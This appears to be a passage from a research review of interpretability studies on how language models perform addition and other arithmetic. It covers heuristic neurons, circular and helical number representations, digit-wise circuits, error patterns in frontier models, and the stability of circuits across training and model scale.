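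2. Three attention heads, in layers 2, 15 and 16, copy the minus sign, 68 and 226 to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer.
3. From layer 16 onward, MLP neurons at that position respond to patterns in the two numbers or in their difference. One in layer 24 fires when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.
4. Each of these neurons raises the score of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the highest.

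The researchers then kept all the MLP layers and a few attention heads (six for addition or subtraction) and replaced everything else with its average output. This circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance across the four basic operations, judged by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score. The circuit still contained every MLP neuron, but a narrower test found that the model needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the layers that produce the answer. Both results apply only to problems the model already answered correctly.

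The researchers looked at the patterns that activate these neurons, then defined several types of heuristic, such as responding to a range of values, a remainder after division or a pattern of digits. To test a neuron against a heuristic that fits, say, 500 problems, they took the 500 problems that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60% of them fit the heuristic. By this test, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic. The threshold is loose, and each neuron could match any of a long list of ranges, remainders and patterns, so the figure doesn't mean that 91% follow a simple rule exactly.

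Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics matter. In the first, the researchers switched off every neuron of a given type, such as those that respond to an even first number. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they listed the heuristics that should apply to a single problem and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. The neurons' labels can therefore be used to predict which ones the model depends on for a particular problem.

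Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On the failed problems, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, even though there were more of them on average, not fewer as the researchers had first suspected. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might fail to fire for 226 − 68, or fire but barely raise the score of 158. The researchers concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table of answers.

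*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later tested whether these neurons serve only bare equations, by giving Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats and mostly implemented the same types of heuristic in each. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the later layers can use these neurons' output in any of the formats. The result is weaker evidence about how the neurons compute the answer, because the copied activity may already have contained the answer.

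### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. After GPT-J's first layer, one direction in its internal state rose almost in a straight line with the number, while others repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100 and modeled the state for a number *a* as

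$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C*, fitted to the data, assigns each of the nine values a direction in the model's state. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. This version has four circles that share one line.

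As in the rotation algorithm, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

As in modular addition, a single circle with a long period barely separates neighboring numbers. Neighbors are 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, compared with 36° on the circle of ten. A line has the same weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a very accurate line to GPT-J's numbers and tried to add along it. For sums up to 100, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

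To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced its state for the first number with the formula's version of *a*. They then measured how much the right answer's logit rose. For comparison, they patched in the actual state, a polynomial fit, and a summary of the state that kept only the directions along which it varied most. At the best layer for each, the logit rose by these amounts:

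| Task | Actual state | Helix | Main directions of variation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

Patching in the helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the actual state for addition and 95% for subtraction. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the main directions of variation, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the formula leaves out. But the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data, because patching in the result had no effect when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the formula.

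Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J gets from the two numbers to their sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token. MLP neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. They suspect that the neurons build the new helix by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the rotation algorithm, but they couldn't isolate that step. Their evidence therefore supports a circular representation of the sum more strongly than any particular way of computing it. The fit for the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they suspect uses other methods as well.

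GPT-J's errors fit the circular account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to more than 10, as they would be if the model were forgetting to carry. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the last stage, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also score well.

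*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that the right answer can be present internally even when the output is wrong. The researchers trained probes to predict the first digit of three-digit sums from the model's internal state. A probe that read only an angle did as well as a small neural network, which suggests that the model represents digits in a circle. In the deeper layers, probes recovered the right digit more than 90% of the time, although the model had answered half of the test problems incorrectly. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes recover the digit from partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into the right output.

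Models may get longer sums wrong for another reason. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which models adding numbers of about ten digits tended to be off by one in a digit because noise pushed an internal carry signal across a boundary.

### Separate paths for size and last digit

Anthropic's researchers used the method in *Circuit Tracing* to find a division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a *transcoder*, which is trained to produce similar outputs using more interpretable parts called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can then trace how features influence each other on a given prompt.

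For 36 + 59, the trace contains two paths:

- One path works with approximate values. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other works with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model can therefore get the right answer without an explicit carry, as long as its estimate is off by less than 5. Yet when the researchers asked how it got 95, its explanation was the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and add the tens.

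The features for pairs of last digits act as a small memorized addition table inside a method that works for many larger sums. They are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict a journal's publication year, which it could work out from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. The feature for 6 + 9 was active, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This intervention is important because tracing the computation through a substitute model may not show how the original model works.

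### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models calculate the units, tens and hundreds separately. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the pair of digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both require 7 + 1 in the units, so a units neuron should respond similarly to both sums and differently to sums with another pair of units digits.

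The researchers then copied these neurons' activity from one sum into another. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578, and 261 + 512 with 773. Copying only the units neurons' activity from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such copying changed the answer to exactly the expected number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For subtraction, the rates were 49%, 19.5% and 51%.

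The separation between the digit circuits is incomplete. Swapping the units neurons raised the probability of the expected answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units changed. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that belonged to one of them made up about 60% of all MLP neurons per layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

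Addition and subtraction seem to use mostly different neurons within this arrangement. Among the 100 neurons most sensitive to each position, the two operations shared only 9% to 20%. This is compatible with the helix account, because two operations can use different neurons to transform the same representation of numbers. For example, on a circle of ten, adding 8 turns the angle forward by 288° and subtracting 8 turns it back by the same amount.

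How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what it has to compute in each pass. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so for 347 + 231 it only has to produce the 5 at first and can leave the other digits to later passes. After the model has brought the two numbers together, Baeumel and colleagues found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds digit, some sensitive to the tens digit for a few layers, and none that met their threshold for the units digit.

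### One mechanism or several?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the rotation algorithm and the bag of heuristics as opposing views. But a neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 could do so by reading circles. Suppose it reads the position of the sum *s* on the circles of 10, 5 and 2, adds the three readings and passes on only what exceeds 1:

$$\text{activity}(s)=\max\left(0,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{5}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{2}-1\right)$$

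The three cosines add up to 3 if *s* ends in 5 and to at most 0.5 otherwise, so the neuron fires only for 5, 15, 25 and so on. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could similarly use the circle of 100, where those numbers lie close together, and the line to exclude 50 to 80.

This shows that the accounts are compatible, but not that models work this way. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so researchers can always describe a neuron with such a pattern in terms of circles. To find out whether the circles matter, they have to check whether the neuron's weights line up with the circles the model uses, and whether moving the sum to a different position on those circles changes the answer to match.

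In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the main step of addition in Llama-3.1-8B in the MLP neurons of layer 18. Only 28 of these neurons, or 0.2%, wrote strongly to the directions that held the answer. Removing those 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. In 18 + 4, for example, the outputs of the period-10 group combine into an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22. The match in periods is more informative than the fact that the neurons write to circles that represent the answer, because the researchers chose these neurons for writing to the answer's directions.

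Two of the neurons look just like heuristics. One responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other to two even numbers. When the researchers removed both, probability shifted from the right answer to neighboring numbers, which have the wrong parity. So these heuristics help place the sum on the circle of two.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the sum's position on the circles directly, and the model's answers shifted toward the new sum. They had to make the circular signal ten times as strong as usual, so the later layers probably use other information too.

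A neuron that seems to detect "ends in 5" could be writing to a circle, reading from one, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons in layer 18 write the sum onto circles. In GPT-J, the layers after 18 mostly read from a representation of the sum that earlier layers built. Nikankin and colleagues took their heuristic neurons from layer 16 onward, so they probably included both neurons that write the sum and neurons that read it.

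The Llama study also suggests how neurons could build the circles, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. If one reading follows cos ω*a* and the other cos ω*b*, then

$$\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b=\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos\omega(a-b)$$

Several neurons could cancel one another's *a* − *b* terms and leave the position of the sum. When the model answered questions about months, weekdays or hours, each factor depended on one input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In plain addition, both factors of every neuron depended on both numbers, so the exact calculation is still unclear.

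When asked for the month six months after August, Llama uses the same neurons as for ordinary addition, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When researchers copied the model's internal answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months, it answered February. Llama also represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by rotating around it, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate.

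The features in the parallel-path account also correspond closely to neurons, at least in Llama. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit, the tens digit or the parity of a sum. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined three transcoders for the addition circuit that Feucht and colleagues had studied. Most of the features that wrote to the answer's directions matched neurons already found in that circuit, and only those features had strong effects. Removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features and heuristic neurons therefore probably describe the same mechanism in Llama, but this doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in the same way.

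Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics are similarly linked to their own account. In a small check of the neurons most sensitive to each digit, they found that a neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. A neuron can therefore implement a heuristic and also be part of a more organized calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that exact and heuristic calculation could also coexist in one model.

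Accounts still differ over how the model combines the digits. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the model picks the number ending in 2 that is closest to an estimate of about 578, it should answer 582. If it computes each digit separately, it should answer 572. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582, which favors the view that the model computes digits separately. But the two predictions match for some pairs, and the copied neurons may also have carried some information about the sum's size. A cleaner test would change the sum's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, leave the line and the longer periods unchanged, and check whether the tens digit ever changes.

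## Arithmetic mechanisms in smaller and larger language models

Researchers have found heuristic neurons and circular number codes in language models that range from poor to nearly perfect at addition. This suggests that a model can get much better at arithmetic and still use this kind of mechanism. The strength of this evidence depends on the comparison, because some researchers followed a single model through training, while others compared separate models, which differ in much besides their skill at arithmetic.

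### One model during training

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They chose Pythia-6.9B because its developers had released checkpoints from throughout training. They analyzed the checkpoint at step 23,000, about a sixth of the way through, and then one every 10,000 steps up to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, with the share that already matched their final heuristic rising steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint. At each checkpoint, these matching neurons supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' total effect. The rest came from neurons that later lost their role.

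To check for another mechanism, the researchers repeated their test of switching off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem the model had answered correctly. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, while switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. If the model had another way to reach these answers, it should have kept getting some of them right.

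This looks like extension, though some of the parts were replaced. However, the study began at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it couldn't detect a mechanism that was replaced while the model was first learning to calculate. If a similar study of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network had started once the network could answer new problems, it would have found the rotation algorithm but missed the memorized answers that came before it.

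A neuron could also keep the same heuristic label while its computation changes. For example, a neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 might at first respond to a learned list of digit pairs and later to the sum's position on a circle. The study is therefore better evidence that neurons kept their roles than that they kept computing in the same way.

### Weak and strong models

Pythia-6.9B never became good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues tested it and three other models on bare equations with numbers from 0 to 300:

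| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The weaker models' division scores are misleading because the models had to give only the whole-number part of the answer, which is 0 for half of the problems.

Despite these gaps, all four models share the same layout, in which attention heads supply the numbers and later MLP neurons produce the answer. The answer-producing layers begin at layer 14 of 32 in Pythia, 17 of 28 in GPT-J, 16 of 32 in Llama3-8B and 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B. In every model, switching off the heuristic neurons that match a problem does more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons. The effect is stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. If the best model had moved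 to a different mechanism, switching off its heuristic neurons should have hurt it less.

But these tests used only problems that the model being tested had answered correctly, which for Pythia were fewer than a third of the additions. They show that weak and strong models use similar parts on problems they can solve, but not whether Llama uses the same neurons for sums Pythia gets right as for sums Pythia gets wrong. Comparing the two Llama models doesn't help explain gains in addition, because both score 97%.

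The models compared for number codes differ in accuracy by a similar amount, but the comparison has more obvious confounds. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helical codes in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which got about 80% of two-digit sums right, and in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98%. These models all have 6 to 8 billion parameters, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Llama is newer and was trained on far more text. The researchers also worded the prompts differently, asking the two older models to output only a number and introducing Llama's sum as a correct addition problem.

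The sum's helix fits less well in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. This suggests a difference in mechanism, but it is poor evidence that higher accuracy brings a new algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the cause is an architectural difference, since Llama's MLP neurons multiply two values computed from their input, while those in GPT-J and Pythia use only one. Zhong and colleagues had already seen small networks switch between the Clock and Pizza algorithms when their attention changed, with no change in accuracy.

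### Larger and smaller models from one family

Comparing models within the Llama 3 family removes some of these differences. Baeumel and colleagues found separate neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in both the 8B and the 70B model, as well as in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how often copying one digit's neurons from another sum changed the answer to exactly the expected number:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
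|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The copying worked about half as often in the 70B model as in the 8B one, but it was more precise. Copying the units neurons lowered the original answer's probability by 79 percentage points in the 8B model, and 39% of that loss went to the expected answer. In the 70B model, the drop was only 37 points, but 63% of it went to the expected answer. The larger model may have additional units neurons that the selection missed, or a second mechanism that doesn't work digit by digit, and these figures fit either explanation.

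Better addition doesn't explain the difference between the Llama models, because both got every sum in this test right. Size may not explain it either. OLMo 2 7B is about as large as Llama 3 8B and nearly as accurate, at 99%, yet the two differ by 21 points on the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues also chose the cutoff for including neurons separately for each circuit, which adds to the variation.

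Naganna and colleagues studied smaller members of the family, where ability does vary. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the heuristic neurons shared by equations, code and word problems were both necessary and sufficient for the late stage of the calculation. The last row of this table comes from their counts of heuristic labels for addition. It gives the share of labels that describe the sum, such as its range or its digits, as opposed to the two numbers being added:

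| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication accuracy, as equations | 21% | 65% | 75% |
| Multiplication accuracy, as Python code | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Addition labels that describe the sum | 56% | 76% | 79% |

The larger models rely more on neurons that respond to the sum itself. This could be reweighting, in which the same types of heuristic are present at every size but in different proportions. It could also be an effect of depth, because the 1B model has few layers left in which neurons could respond to a finished sum. A probe can't reliably read the answer until layer 14 of 16 in the 1B model, compared with layer 18 of 28 in the 3B model and layer 19 of 32 in the 8B model.

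Larger models might also do better at multiplication partly because they put the same kinds of neurons into the right state more reliably. Writing the problems as code raised the 1B model's accuracy by 52 points, almost as much as switching to a model eight times the size. In the 8B model, copying the shared neurons' activity from a successful run in another format corrected 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, though the copied activity may simply supply the answer, as with addition.

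These three models are not independent, however. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and then training them partly to match the outputs of larger Llama models. The two smaller models may therefore have inherited their heuristic neurons, and a small model trained from scratch might do arithmetic differently.

### Number codes across families

Models from different developers represent numbers in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, they checked whether numbers close together in one were also close together in the other. Numbers matched more closely than a random sample of other tokens, although the Phi models matched less well than the rest.

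The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in all eight models. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but the models agreed less on the frequencies for other tokens. In modular addition, by contrast, each small network learned its own few frequencies. Language models all learn from decimal notation, which probably favors the same periods.

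Models that share a code may still use different algorithms, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from numbers represented on circles. But Štefánik and colleagues linked the code to accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes designed for wave-like codes recovered the right result more often when the model went on to answer correctly. In tests on three models, they corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing the internal state toward the wave-like code for the right answer.

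If imprecise codes cause many errors, a model could improve by making its existing code more precise, which would extend its mechanism rather than replace it. The intervention only partly supports this because it supplies the correct answer. It shows that later layers can use a precise code, but not why the original code was imprecise. The study also excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters.

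### Evidence for different mechanisms

Two studies seem to contradict this continuity. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) argue that Gemma 2 2B changes its algorithm as addition problems get harder. They sorted the problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered for each class.

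The classes fell into three groups. When both numbers had the same length, the most important heads were mainly in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they were concentrated in the early and late layers. For all other problems, they were spread through the network and included many heads from the other two groups. The abstract illustrates the change with four-digit and eight-digit addition, but both belong to the equal-length group, where the paper reports generally similar circuits.

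Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads because they thought heads do the calculating and MLP neurons mostly retrieve facts. Work on addition in other models has found nearly the opposite, with heads fetching the numbers and MLP neurons combining them. Gemma 2 reads one digit at a time, so the distance between digits in the same column depends on how long the numbers are. The model may need different heads to find those digits even if it then adds them in the same way. The result is therefore good evidence that the parts change, but only weak evidence that the algorithm does.

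It also concerns easy and hard problems within one model, so it can't show what happens when a model improves. But it suggests that a model that learns to add numbers of new lengths might start using extra heads for them and keep the old ones for the lengths it could already handle. That would be extension, even if the hardest problems depended mostly on new parts.

The other challenge comes from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* by Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), who fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on additions of up to 15 digits and probed its internal state at the point where it begins its answer. A linear probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and that of the second 98.1% of the time. It recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, neurons produce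 a circular representation of the sum's last digit. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the smaller model adds in some other way.

It is doubtful that this result can be taken at face value, though. The fine-tuned model got 94.4% of additions right at the lengths it had trained on, so it must work out the last digit somewhere. The probe used pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, about half of which add up to 1,000 or more. Llama writes those sums as two tokens with the last digit in the second, so the model doesn't need that digit when it starts to answer. For smaller sums, the state could make the token 578 likely without representing numbers that end in 8 in a way that a linear probe can separate from other numbers. Naganna and colleagues also found neurons in the original Llama-3.2-1B that respond to the sum's digits and remainders.

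Barman and colleagues then trained another copy with an added numerical code for each number and extra rewards for encoding digits and carries. The probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit rose to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy on sums of lengths seen in training rose only to 97.7%. The model's accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training rose from 0.1% to 26.7%, but with three or four extra digits it was still only 0.1%. So two copies of one model can add almost equally well at the lengths they were trained on, even when a probe's results on them differ greatly.

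### What errors suggest about frontier models

The evidence about the most capable commercial models comes mainly from their mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Without a tool for running code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. The error rates describe that generation of models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

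Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, for example treating 555555 + 123456 as 5555550 + 123456. In a *close carry* error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or the column adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. These two kinds account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

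Misalignments seem to come from failing to match up digits rather than failing to add them. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, with any remainder in a shorter last group, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to group digits the same way, and its most common misalignment was a shift of three places. The Gemini models appear to read digits one at a time, and they usually shifted a number by one place.

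Close carries, where a column adds up to about 9 or 10, reveal more about the calculation. A model writes its answer from left to right, so for each digit it has to predict whether the columns to its right will produce a carry. A rough estimate can distinguish a column that adds up to 5 from one that adds up to 14, but not 9 from 10. Approximate calculations like those in smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of a sum's size, would probably cause errors at this boundary. Such errors are weak evidence of continuity, because a different mechanism that also estimates carries could fail at the same point.

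Bie and colleagues compared these errors with a simple model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting through *n* of them is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. Leaving other errors aside, the model gets 74% of such sums right if *p* is 2%, and 93% if *p* falls to 0.5%. A large gain in accuracy could therefore come from the same mechanism with less noise. The formula's predictions often matched where the first carry error occurred, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, but the formula overestimated how likely several models were to err on the last close carry.

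Some of the models in this test were reasoning models, which may have worked through steps before giving their short answers, so their errors may not all reflect what happens in a single pass. Studying the models' internals would help settle this, but researchers have mostly studied the mechanisms of addition in much smaller or older systems: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Anthropic's traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku are the exception among commercial models, but they cover individual prompts. None of these studies includes a model that Bie and colleagues tested. Gemma 3 27B would be a good first model to study, because its weights are public and its carry errors fit the simple formula best. Researchers could look for an internal carry signal and check whether it is close to the boundary between carrying and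 not carrying when a column adds up to 9 or 10.

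## Circuits for simple language tasks across model sizes

Most studies of arithmetic compared a handful of models after training. For a few simple language tasks, researchers have traced circuits at several sizes within one family and at many points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, following each one through 300 billion tokens of training text. They used four tasks:

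| Task | Example | The model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary over John |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he over she |
| Greater than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33–99 over 00–32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are over is |

### The indirect-object circuit

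In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete the sentence with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models do it in three steps:

1. At the second "John", induction heads and *duplicate-token heads* detect that the name has appeared before. Induction heads occur in models of many sizes and support many other tasks.
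2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) use this information to steer the next group of heads away from John.
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to Mary and copy it to the end of the sentence. *Copy-suppression heads* lower the score of John, which appears twice.

To find the parts involved, the researchers estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLP blocks mattered. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They replaced the states passed along connections outside this set with states from a sentence with the opposite answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

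Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size, as the models learned the task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing across sizes as support for the quantization model, since all Pythia models train on the same text and so encounter each skill equally often.

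Some individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head helped with the greater-than task by favoring the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show the same behavior more strongly. The model's performance stayed steady because other heads compensated for the losses.

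The steps of the indirect-object algorithm were more stable than the heads that performed them. To score each step, the researchers disabled one group of heads only along its route to the next group, then divided the resulting drop in performance by the drop from disabling everything that could affect that next group. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect in the last step, and scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. None of the scores shifted dramatically during training, even when individual heads changed roles. The steps were also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest model did not use duplicate-token heads.

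So training replaced some of the parts but not the algorithm. However, the researchers took the algorithm's steps from the finished circuit and began scoring a model only once it had all the relevant types of head, so their test can't show whether the model chose the name differently before then. With a score of 50%, the model could also be reaching the answer in other ways.

Larger models used more parts in their circuits. The correlation between model size and part count ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. Larger models also tended to keep more of the same parts from one checkpoint to the next, though the pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably late in training.

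### Testing for a shared algorithm

Tigges and colleagues could compare algorithms only because they already had a detailed description of one. Sun and Toneva developed a test that doesn't need a description. It takes two models, A and B, and makes variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. It then checks whether the internal states of one A variant are closer to those of another A variant or to those of a B variant. Two sets of states are closer if a linear transformation can convert one into the other with less error. The test repeats this comparison many times, including with the roles of A and B reversed.

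If the models share an algorithm, the variant from the same model should be closer only about half the time. If *q* is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

$$\text{congruity}=1-|2q-1|$$

The score is 1 when *q* is 50% and 0 when *q* is 100%.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They built six hand-written algorithms into transformers that check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting and duplicate-checking algorithms averaged 0.01, so the test also detects partial similarity.

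For the indirect-object task, researchers made ten variants of each language model and compared their internal states on 200 sentences. The average similarity score was 0.73 among Pythia models of different sizes, 0.92 among GPT-2 models and 0.13 between the two families. For a single pair of models, a score of 0.92 could mean that a variant of the same model was closer than a variant of the other model 54% of the time, and a score of 0.13 that it was closer 93.5% of the time. On this test, family mattered more than size. Earlier circuit studies had also suggested this. For example, copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 lower the model's score for the right name, but in Pythia they help by lowering its score for the wrong one.

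The low score between families is harder to interpret than the high scores within them. Two models could carry out the same steps even if no linear transformation can match their states. The hand-built variants also had different architectures and weights. Each language model's variants, however, were altered copies of one trained network and so were likely to resemble each other anyway. Comparing models of the same design trained from different random starts would be a useful control. Sun and Toneva also found that two pairs matched better than expected, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, and could not fully explain why.

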